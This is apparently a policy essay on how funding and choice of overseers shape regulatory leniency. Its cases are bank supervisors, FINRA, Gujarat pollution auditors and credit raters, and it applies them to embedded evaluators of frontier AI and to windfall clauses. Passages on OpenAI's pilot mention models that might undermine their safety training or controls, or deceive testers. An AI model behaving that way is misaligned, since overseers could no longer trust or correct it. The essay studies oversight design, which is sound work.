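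The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2011) describes the Senate findings as a case of regulatory capture, since OTS had long promoted the interests of the thrifts it regulated. Most of the case is strong by Carpenter and Moss's three tests. A bank supervisor's job is to keep banks sound, so the public interest is fairly easy to define, and OTS's own files show that the agency knew WaMu was falling short. The hardest part is identifying what the industry did to cause the inaction. Countrywide openly switched supervisors, but WaMu could have influenced OTS without doing anything, because OTS would have known it was free to leave.

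Fees aren't the only possible cause. House prices were rising, the loans looked profitable, and many officials distrusted heavy regulation. The Treasury inspector general's office found the same fault in the OCC. It reported that both agencies often spotted early warning signs at banks that later failed, but didn't act early or forcefully enough.

Supervisors with other sources of money have made similar mistakes. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank collapsed within a few months in 2023, in three of the four largest bank failures in American history. Tarullo (2026) notes that nearly everyone, including the agencies themselves, put much of the blame on supervision. The banks' federal supervisors were the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, neither of which relies on examination fees. Bank supervisors often seem to see a problem and fail to act on it, and the threat of losing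 a big payer is at most one of the reasons.

Congress abolished OTS, the most notorious supervisor, in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the OCC absorbed it the following year. The remaining supervisors continued to compete for banks, and a large number of small banks then reportedly switched from federal to state charters.

### Same bank, different examiner

Comparisons of banks under different supervisors are hard to interpret. If one group is weaker, its supervisor may have been lax, or banks that were already weak may have sought out a lax supervisor. Agarwal and colleagues found a way to avoid this problem.

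A 1994 law lets state and federal supervisors take turns examining a state-chartered bank, so that the bank doesn't have two examinations in the same year. They alternate every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks, regardless of the bank's condition. Because the bank had no say over which supervisor came next, the researchers could compare how the two rated the same bank under the same rules.

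They used examinations from 1996 to 2010. After each one, the examiners score the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on six subjects: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity, and sensitivity to market risk. They also give it an overall score, known as a CAMELS rating after the initials. Banks care about these ratings because a bad one raises the price of deposit insurance and can prevent a merger or a new branch.

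Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%. The researchers describe this as almost twice as many, although the ratio is nearer 1.6 to 1. The federal share rose to 69% for downgrades to a score of 3 or worse, the range that indicates real concern. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades. A typical bank's rating therefore got worse after a federal visit and partly recovered after the next state one.

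The two kinds of supervisor disagreed most about the quality of a bank's management. Examiners have to rely on their own judgement more on this subject than on any other, and AI supervisors would face many questions that also depend on judgement.

The banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits in the months after a federal examination than after a state one. Some of these changes began up to six months before the federal examiners arrived, which suggests that banks were preparing for a stricter examination. The researchers found no sign that federal examiners made banks lend less.

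Perhaps the federal supervisors were simply too harsh. Several of the study's results make that less likely:

- States with a wider gap between federal and state ratings had more bank failures.
- Banks in those states had repaid less of the bailout money they received in the financial crisis.
- When the FDIC sold off the assets of troubled banks, it got worse prices in those states.
- A bank on which the federal examiners had been unusually tough, compared with the state's, was more likely to get into severe trouble later. A gap one standard deviation wider (roughly, a typical difference between banks) raised the chance by 40%.

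These are correlations, and states with many failing banks might differ from others in ways that the researchers couldn't measure. The researchers also considered whether alternating soft and tough examiners could be a sensible way to save money, but that wouldn't explain why the soft examiners kept reversing the tough ones' ratings. Before the rotation began, both supervisors examined these banks every year. When the federal examiners started coming only every other time, the banks' ratings became more generous than those of similar national banks and thrifts.

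Esther George, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, objected that the researchers didn't understand how cooperative the examination process is. It probably is cooperative, but that makes it harder to explain why the same bank's rating should rise and fall depending on who examines it. A more serious limitation is that the rotation covered only banks in fairly good health, most of them small, and nobody has run the same test on a bank like WaMu.

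### Were the fees to blame?

State banking departments charge the banks they examine, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC examine the same banks for free. Fees are therefore an obvious possible explanation for state supervisors' greater leniency, and Agarwal and colleagues tested them along with several others. The table shows how much more lenient state supervisors became, relative to federal ones, when each factor changed by one standard deviation.

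| Change of one standard deviation | Extra leniency of state supervisors |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment in the state | About 50% |
| A larger bank | About 30% |
| Fewer state examiners who later got jobs in finance | About 25% |
| Slower growth in house prices | About 20% |
| Less spending on training examiners | About 10% |

The local economy had the largest effect. State officials seem to have been more lenient with banks when people were losing their jobs, presumably because a crackdown could lead to more job losses and less lending in the state. This is understandable, but it means supervision was most lenient when banks were most likely to be in trouble. States with better-trained and more experienced examiners were closer to the federal standard, but the number of examiners per bank made no clear difference.

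The evidence on fees is much weaker. The researchers didn't know what each bank paid, so they used its size as a substitute, because state fees rise with a bank's assets. State supervisors were more lenient toward larger banks. But larger banks also employ more people in the state, are harder to understand, and can change charters more easily, since the cost of changing doesn't grow much with size. Some states also put the fees into a general fund, so the examiners' department may never receive the money. The results therefore don't show whether fees caused the leniency.

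*Inconsistent Regulators* found no link between leniency and several measures of public corruption. It also found that fewer examiners left for finance jobs in the most lenient states, which counts against the idea that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of being hired. But the researchers also use the number of examiners who leave for finance jobs as a sign of how good the examiners are. If banks hire the best examiners, and the hope of a job also makes examiners more lenient, the two effects would partly cancel out. The researchers seem to have changed their minds about capture. The abstract of an earlier version attributes some of the differences between states to industry capture, whereas the 2013 version finds no support for corruption as an explanation.

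Examiners also tended to be more lenient in states where the legislature had a role in the supervisor's budget. This pattern disappeared once the researchers considered all the factors together, so it is only weak evidence that banks may be able to influence a supervisor through the legislature as well as through the fees they pay it.

Separating the effect of fees from the effect of size would require comparing two banks of about the same size that pay different fees, perhaps because they fall on either side of a step in the fee schedule. *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) addresses bank fees directly. A later article, *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union*, lists the 2017 version of that study as a working paper, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on the study.

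*Supranational supervision*, a study of European banks' regulatory capital, found that national supervisors gave larger banks preferential treatment and that a central supervisor removed the bias. That supervisor, the European Central Bank, charges the banks it supervises, so an industry-funded supervisor can still be stricter than national ones. Its distance from the banks' home countries probably explains this more than its funding does. Central supervision also made the banks' own risk models less informative, and some of the riskiest lending moved to smaller banks.

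There is better evidence that banks' freedom to choose their supervisor affects supervision. Agarwal and colleagues found that more new state banks opened, or moved in, where the state supervisor was more lenient than the federal one. This doesn't prove that any supervisor relaxed its standards to attract banks, but it suggests that doing so could have raised its fee income.

They advised Europe to combine local supervisors, who know the banks well, with a more distant supervisor that has an automatic right to step in, especially in hard times and at the largest banks. The FDIC had some of the distant supervisor's role at WaMu, but OTS held it off for years.

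### FINRA

Securities brokers have less choice of regulator than banks do. A brokerage that deals with the public must belong to a registered national association, and the only one is FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that several AI proposals use as their model.

More than 3,000 firms fund FINRA, far more than funded OTS. FINRA charges them according to their revenue, number of employees and trading volume, and it also charges for registering brokers. It keeps the fines it collects, but its policy is to spend them on projects its board approves, not on salaries. A firm that dislikes FINRA can become an investment adviser, supervised by the SEC or a state instead, but it then has to give up business that only brokers may do.

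FINRA's board has 22 seats. One belongs to the chief executive, 11 to "public" governors from outside the industry, and 10 to people from the industry, of whom the member firms elect seven. Neither the industry nor the public governors have a majority. The board itself, rather than the SEC, appoints the public governors. Thomas's plan for an AI regulator would give independent governors a majority.

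The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules, and it can strike out or rewrite existing ones. It can also inspect FINRA and overturn its disciplinary decisions. But when the SEC reviews a penalty, it can only cancel or reduce it, not increase it, and if FINRA never brings a case, there is no decision to review. The SEC can still bring its own case if it has the staff and learns of the problem. This arrangement protects brokers from unfair enforcement better than it protects investors from weak enforcement. The designers of an AI body overseen by the SEC, like the one the White House considered, would need to add a power to reopen decisions that were too lenient.

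FINRA's largest penalty so far was in 2021, when it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million to customers for faults that included misleading information and service outages. The total was about 7% of Robinhood's revenue in the previous year, which is serious for a company of that size but would be trivial for a large bank.

Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, thinks its fines are too low. According to Kahn, he said some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of a few million dollars than to follow the rules properly. Whistleblowers have accused FINRA of doing little about problem brokers at major firms such as JPMorgan Chase. These complaints fit Senator Warren's charge that FINRA favors the firms that fund it, because the largest firms pay the most.

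Kahn reports another complaint, which FINRA's dependence on fees explains less well. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labeled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. Brokerages with records that bad are usually small, so FINRA would have lost little money by offending them. Caution or slowness seems a more likely reason than dependence on their fees.

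FINRA's defenders argue that the realistic alternative is much less supervision. The SEC doesn't have nearly enough examiners to check every brokerage as often as FINRA does, and Congress has shown little interest in paying for more. FINRA can also punish conduct that is unethical but not illegal. FINRA and its predecessor failed to notice the enormous fraud that Bernard Madoff ran alongside a brokerage they supervised, but the SEC, a public agency, also failed to stop him despite receiving six substantial complaints over 16 years.

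Some brokers complain that FINRA is too harsh. In 2024 a small firm, Alpine Securities, persuaded a federal appeals court that FINRA couldn't expel it through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The lawsuit is some evidence against capture, since firms wouldn't need to sue a regulator they controlled. But a regulator that was harsh with small firms and lenient with large ones would draw the same mix of complaints.

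### Could an AI developer leave its supervisor?

An AI developer couldn't escape New York's law, or a national rule about which models a company may release, by moving its headquarters. If distributing models in the United States required going through a standards body like the one Hassabis proposed, the requirement would also cover foreign developers who wanted American users, as Kahn observes. Under such a rule, developers would have much less freedom to choose their regulator than banks have. They would gain that freedom if a law let them choose among states whose approvals counted equally, which would put each state in much the same position as OTS.

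Moving abroad would make more sense for models that a company doesn't release, because a rule about distribution doesn't cover a model that the company trains and uses only internally. Some of the most dangerous work may involve such models. A supervisor with power over them would have to consider that a developer could do its next training run in a country with no such supervisor. Large data centers take years to build, so a sudden move would be difficult, but the biggest developers already rent computing power in several countries.

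A developer might also get lenient treatment without threatening to leave. If state bank examiners were lenient with banks to protect local jobs, an AI regulator may do the same for an industry that supports much of the regional or national economy, even if taxes fund the regulator.

The small number of payers makes the risk of capture worse. If six developers shared an overseer's costs equally, each would pay about 17%, more than WaMu's share of OTS's revenue. If they paid in proportion to their revenue, the largest might pay several times that.

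An overseer that collects a fixed total, as Regulator A does, keeps a steady income when a company leaves, but the remaining companies have to pay more. Suppose six developers split a $60 million bill equally, paying $10 million each. If one leaves, the other five pay $12 million each, and if a second leaves, the remaining four pay $15 million each. Each increase gives the remaining companies another reason to leave. FINRA's members would hardly notice if one firm of average size left, because its share would be divided among more than 3,000 others.

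## Does it matter who pays the auditor or the model evaluator?

A company can usually replace its auditor far more easily than its regulator. Firms pay the accountants, credit rating agencies and many of the safety inspectors that judge them, and a firm that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time. AI evaluators may soon work this way too, since the FRONTIER Act would let developers pay the auditors and verifiers who check them. The best evidence on the effects of such payments comes from an experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India.

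### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that could cause a lot of pollution have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it. The auditor was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the factory's air and water pollution, and send a report to the factory and the state regulator.

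*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the system's rules, which were strict on paper. Auditors needed science or engineering degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for filing false reports. If a factory didn't submit an audit, the regulator could close it or cut off its water and electricity.

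Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Among the factories in the study, those that admitted paying anything paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and reviewed them only cursorily.

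The researchers and the regulator tried a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked 233 at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of a typical audit and leave a small profit.
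- Staff from engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of factories under the old system, so that the researchers could check the accuracy of ordinary audits. Of those audits, 29% falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were only just below it, presumably because a very clean result might have attracted attention. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report compliance falsely, a fall of about 80%.

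Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more honestly at the factories that hadn't chosen or paid them, so it's unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors.

The factories under the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories, and the dirtiest factories had made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to fear from an accurate report. An equally honest AI evaluation might change a developer's behaviour much less if nobody could penalise the developer for a bad result.

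### Which change made the auditors honest?

Every factory in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show what central payment would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. Without the surprise checks, an auditor could have taken both the fixed fee and a bribe. If factories had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have brought in work. Random assignment would have achieved little if the fee hadn't covered the cost of taking measurements.

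The higher fee probably doesn't explain the improvement by itself. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per audit than under the old system, but visiting the factory and taking and analysing the samples cost about 26,000. On average, an auditor who stopped inventing numbers and started measuring would have ended up slightly worse off. It could also have taken the extra fee and continued inventing numbers. Auditors more likely became honest because they feared the surprise checks and knew that an annoyed factory couldn't dismiss them. The researchers also have some evidence, though not from the random assignment, that the accuracy bonuses helped in the second year.

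The old system already had two of the safeguards that lawmakers often propose for AI evaluators. Factories had to change auditors at least every three years, and auditors could lose their certification for lying. Rotation stops an auditor from growing too close to one client, but it does little to prevent leniency if the client picks the replacement. The threat of losing certification is also weak unless someone repeats the auditor's measurements.

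The researchers raised the money for the central fund as part of the study, so the factories in the new system paid nothing for their audits. Most proposals for AI would fill the fund with developers' money instead. Developers share an interest in short tests, and the Gujarat results can't show how much that would matter if they supplied the money.

Pollution is also much easier to check than AI safety. A second team can return to the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment and see whether the numbers roughly agree. Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model would deceive its users, both may be honest. A regulator could catch invented results by having another team rerun a test on the same model, but it would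 struggle to pay a bonus for accuracy when nobody knows the right answer.

### Shopping for credit ratings

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a company or government is to repay its bonds. Investors rely on these ratings, and so do regulators in many countries, but the borrower usually pays for them. A borrower can sound out several agencies and then hire the one with the best opinion of it, so each agency has a reason to be a little more generous than its competitors.

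Shopping for ratings can do harm even if every agency is honest. Suppose an AI developer has built a dangerous model, and three evaluators could test it. All three are careful, but each has a 20% chance of passing the model by mistake. If a regulator assigns one of them at random, the model has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer can ask all three in private and publish only the best result, the chance that at least one passes it is

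1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.488

or nearly 49%. The evaluators haven't lied or lowered their standards, yet the developer has more than doubled its chance of a good report. If it had to pass all three tests, the chance would fall to 0.8%, although more safe models would fail too. Real evaluators probably share some blind spots, which would make these differences smaller.

There is also evidence that payment affects the agencies' own judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This is better evidence than an overall difference in ratings, because the agencies might just use different methods. But an agency's most valuable clients may also be the hardest to rate, so the evidence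 isn't conclusive.

Another 2011 study, by Griffin and Tang, examined a single agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, securities that repackage many separate debts. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and later downgrades were more likely where the two disagreed more. Both teams worked for the same issuer-funded company, so an evaluator can perhaps limit the damage from client funding by separating the staff who make judgements from the staff who deal with clients.

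American reforms have mostly tried to police this conflict of interest without removing it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Congress has also restricted the other services that auditors and rating agencies can sell to the companies they judge. Three former chairmen of the SEC wanted to force companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt it.

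A 2008 settlement addressed ratings shopping more directly. New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the rating agencies to agree that issuers would pay them upfront. An agency paid before it gives an opinion loses less if the issuer dislikes that opinion, but the issuer can still avoid the agency next time. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in force anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

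Nguyen and colleagues consider issuer-paid credit ratings the closest analogy to AI companies paying their own evaluators, and observe that these ratings damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. Losing a client would hurt an evaluator of frontier models even more than it would hurt a rating agency, which has thousands of other clients.

### Who pays the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI?

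In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. These "embedded" evaluators can see more than a tester who receives only a finished model. For example, they may examine models during training or read a model's private reasoning. Anthropic and other companies had pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

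The most prominent evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that studies what frontier models can do and how dangerous they are. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has given a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace.

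Donations pay for METR's work. Elizabeth Barnes, its founder, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR had not accepted payment from frontier AI companies for running evaluations. It also refuses donations that those companies' employees make or direct. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflicts it can't remove.

METR accepts free access to the companies' models, including tokens, the units in which the companies measure use. It uses this access for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If METR came to rely on free access, a company could make its work slower and more expensive by withdrawing it. This is a form of funding dependence, but probably a less dangerous one than dependence on fees, because METR could buy access to any publicly available model if it had the money.

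Anthropic has a very different arrangement with Accenture, a large consulting firm, which it pays directly to test its models and safeguards (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding this kind of work. That would average $200 million a year from Anthropic alone, twenty times the budget of the federal testing center.

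Anthropic's standard is that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is big enough to survive losing this contract, so it may depend on Anthropic less than a small nonprofit would. But it has other business with Anthropic. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. A report that frightened those customers could hurt Accenture's sales. Restrictions like those on what accountants can sell to their audit clients would address some of this problem, but central payment wouldn't.

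Anthropic says it still prefers the pooled or government funding it suggested in June, and that it is paying Accenture itself because neither exists yet. That is a reasonable excuse for a temporary arrangement. But the investment lasts five years, which is long enough for Accenture to build a business around it and for both companies to have something to lose if a new law replaced direct payment.

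OpenAI has chosen METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for its first embedded assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gives the clearest account of the money. Neither the lab nor its staff will take any payment from OpenAI for the six-week project, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and a temporary workspace.

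Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers' intentions, is sending a team of six for four months. The team will examine whether models try to undermine their own safety training or the controls on them. The project builds on Apollo's earlier joint research with OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Evaluators who know a company's methods waste less time, but they may find it awkward to criticise safety techniques they helped to test.

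Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they become deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat experiment suggests that better incentives can overcome at least some of this bias. But its auditors spent about three days a year at each factory, whereas embedded evaluators may work beside a developer's staff for months.

### What the companies can keep out of the reports

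Evaluators who refuse a company's money still need its permission to see anything. They must also agree to limits on what they publish, and these limits differ between the two companies.

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's published conclusions but can require METR to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic's other evaluators, including Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish. The evaluator that Anthropic pays therefore has less freedom to publish than METR, which it doesn't pay.

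METR's first big report under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much the right to redact can matter. METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

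Earlier in the year, METR had assessed AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), nothing important to the report's conclusions was missing apart from the omissions it pointed out. One comparison is weak evidence, but deeper access will probably lead to more redactions, because evaluators see more that a company has a good commercial reason to hide. Readers then have to trust the evaluator's judgement without seeing much of the evidence, so who funds the evaluator matters more.

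There is no sign that METR softened its findings to keep its access. On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the company's August report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic can't have welcomed that disagreement, but it was fairly mild, and nobody knows how a developer would treat an evaluator that called on it to stop a release.

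OpenAI's agreement with Transluce is more restrictive. OpenAI can review the report before publication and request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce keeps editorial control and can disclose if the restrictions significantly affected its conclusions. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models, so the public wouldn't learn from Transluce if that model deceived its testers. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people outside the company's management will see the unedited findings.

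OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It has sensible reasons to check people who will see its secrets. But the staff of an evaluator that hopes to return may hesitate to make requests that will annoy the company, and Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a broader assessment whose terms it hasn't settled. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which makes an unreasonable refusal more embarrassing for OpenAI.

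Sam Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but also thinks the program falls short of Altman's pledge. As he notes, OpenAI set up the program voluntarily, so nobody could force the company to continue it.

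Transluce depends on OpenAI's cooperation, though not on its fees. The factories in Gujarat couldn't withhold their cooperation, because the law required them to admit the auditor. Nguyen and colleagues propose writing access and several years of funding into the same agreement, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either one. They would also keep industry money away from the people who define what "safe" means and spend it on testing tools that all evaluators could share.

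### Certifiers that developers choose

Several proposals would make private evaluators a permanent part of AI regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government-licensed private bodies certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that met a certifier's standards would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

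The government could license as many certifiers as it liked, and they would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Developers would presumably pay the certifier they chose, since competing on cost would otherwise make little sense. Ball thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly to AI, and wants to try different approaches because nobody yet knows which will work best. Trying several has an advantage over relying on a single regulator, which might commit early to a bad test.

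But developers would have much the same freedom that factories had under Gujarat's old system. They could choose the certifier that asked the fewest difficult questions, or leave the system altogether. Suppose the certificate's protection from lawsuits is worth $50 million a year to a developer. The developer will stay only while the certifier's fees and the cost of meeting its standards total less than that. If every certifier became stricter and the total rose to $60 million, the developer would do better to give up the protection and face the lawsuits.

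Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom", and the government would oversee the certifiers. Gujarat's regulator also oversaw its auditors and could strike them off, but they didn't report honestly until somebody began checking their work. The legal protection also makes leniency riskier, because if a lenient certifier approved a careless developer, people harmed by someone's misuse of the model might lose the chance to sue the developer.

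### Verifiers that the government helps to choose

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is closer to Gujarat's new system. Government examiners would do all the work at first, because there isn't yet a healthy market of private verifiers. Once an official certified that there were enough good verifiers for a particular kind of risk, such as cyberattacks, each developer would face two examinations for that risk. The government would do one, and a licensed verifier of the developer's choice would do the other. If the market matured further, a second verifier, assigned by the government, would usually do the government's examination.

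The government would always do some of the examinations itself, so that its staff stayed skilled enough to check the verifiers' work. It alone would decide penalties and judge whether a developer's safety plan was good enough. Passing an examination would not protect a developer from lawsuits. If a verifier had any protection from lawsuits, that protection would shrink as the system came to rely on the verifier.

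Developers would pay for the examinations through a fund that the regulator ran. This would help prevent secret bonuses or late payment after a bad report. But if a developer chooses the verifier, the verifier still depends on that developer for work and so has a reason to please it. To remove that incentive, somebody else has to choose the verifier. ARI's proposal does this for only one of the two examinations. It also doesn't specify who would set the fee, which in Gujarat had to be high enough to pay for real measurements.

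ARI would also limit the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from any one developer, and adjust the limit to the size of the market. With so few developers, the limit couldn't be very low. Under a 10% limit, for example, a verifier would need at least ten customers. The rule would therefore favor large firms with other business, such as Accenture, over small specialists.

Comparing the two examinations may be the most useful part of the plan. If they differed sharply, the regulator would review both and could withdraw the license of a verifier that had acted in bad faith. Over time, the regulator could also check whether the verifiers that developers chose were more lenient than those it assigned, much as the researchers who studied American banks compared state and federal examiners.

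ARI lists five kinds of risk, so six developers would produce 30 pairs of examinations in each round. Suppose the two verifiers disagree in ten of those pairs. If both kinds of verifier were equally strict, the developer's choice would be the more lenient in about five. The chance that it would be the more lenient in nine or ten is only about 1%, so that would be strong evidence of a problem. Seven out of ten could easily be luck, so the regulator might need several rounds to detect a smaller bias.

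The comparison would fail if the verifiers the government assigned were lenient too. They might be, because a verifier assigned to one developer this year could hope that another developer would choose it next year. The Gujarat experiment gives some reason for optimism. Many of its auditors were also looking for work from factories under the old system, and they still reported more honestly at the factories the researchers had assigned to them. But they knew that someone might repeat their measurements, and AI verifiers would need to expect that their work might be checked too.

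## Could windfall pledges and AI fortunes pay for independent watchdogs?

METR can turn down AI companies' fees because donors pay for its work, and much more donated money may soon be available. Anthropic, its founders and its staff have pledged stock worth nearly $250 billion at the company's November 2026 IPO price. The foundation that controls OpenAI also owns a very large stake in it. Researchers have also proposed a windfall clause, a binding promise by a company to give away a share of any extremely large future profits from AI. But very little of this money is reserved for oversight, and most of it would come from people who benefit when an AI company does well.

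### What a windfall clause would require

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies sign a contract to give part of any windfall profits to an organisation that would distribute the money. They wanted to compensate people who lose their jobs to AI and to spread its wealth beyond a few companies' shareholders. A clause could also name watchdogs as recipients, though funding watchdogs wasn't one of the researchers' aims.

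The amount a company owes would depend on its yearly profit before income tax, as a share of world output. The rate would rise with each band of profit, as with an income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues offered the rates below as an illustration. The dollar amounts assume world output of $120 trillion a year, roughly the present level.

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Share of the profit in this band that the company owes |
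|---|---|---|
| 0%–0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1%–1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1%–10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| 10%–100% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

In 2020 only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of world output. At least one AI developer has since passed the threshold. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $132 billion after tax in 2025, or roughly $160 billion before tax. Under these rates it would owe

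0.01 × ($160 billion − $120 billion) = $0.4 billion

That is only 0.25% of its profit but forty times the yearly budget of the federal testing center. Anthropic would owe nothing, because it would be far below the threshold even if it had no costs. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Sataua (2026) in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*.

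The large payments start at a profit of $1.2 trillion. Alphabet would reach that threshold in about nine and a half years if its profit grew by 30% a year and world output by 5%, or in about three years if its profit doubled every year. A company that earned 2% of world output, or $2.4 trillion, would owe about $251 billion, roughly a tenth of its profit.

### Why a company might sign early

A company can cheaply promise to give away money it will probably never earn. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company that in 2019 had a 1% chance of making $5 trillion a year by 2060, when world output would be $268 trillion. It would then owe $488 billion a year. They discounted the future payments by 10% a year, about what it costs internet software firms to raise money, and multiplied the result by the 1% chance. The promise would have cost the company $649 million in 2019, around 60% more than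 the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

If the company instead has a 50% chance of earning the profits, and they are only ten years away, the same calculation gives a cost of about $850 billion, 1,300 times as much. A board that expects enormous profits is therefore much less likely to sign, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues regard the project as urgent.

The low expected cost also helps make the promise legal. Directors have to act in their company's interests, but American courts judge a decision by what the directors could reasonably expect when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to stock options. Facebook was valued at $100 million in 2005 and gave Mark Zuckerberg options later that year. He eventually made more than $5.3 billion from them, but that didn't make the grant improper.

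In return, a company that signed might attract customers and staff more easily and face less political risk. O'Keefe and colleagues list a lower chance of "adverse regulation" among the benefits, and suggest that governments would be slower to tax or seize a company that had promised to share its profits. A promise that may never cost the company anything could therefore help it fend off a regulator today, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to fund oversight with the clause.

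They cite an odd precedent from the Belgian Congo, where the mining company Union Minière made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, the company offered the colonial government a large sum for social welfare. The governor declined because accepting would have drawn attention to how much the company had made.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) modelled mathematically when companies racing to build very powerful AI would join a windfall clause. In the model, companies gained from joining in a wide range of cases, and joined more often when the race was more dangerous. That is encouraging, but real boards may behave differently. No leading AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause so far.

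### Could a company get out of it?

The AI safety researcher Jan Leike doubted that the promise would hold. In a critique written in 2020 and later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, he pointed out that a company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for that year alone. He seems to have assumed a clause that takes nearly everything above $1 trillion. Under the rates in the table, the company would owe about $2 trillion, so it could still rationally spend up to that much.

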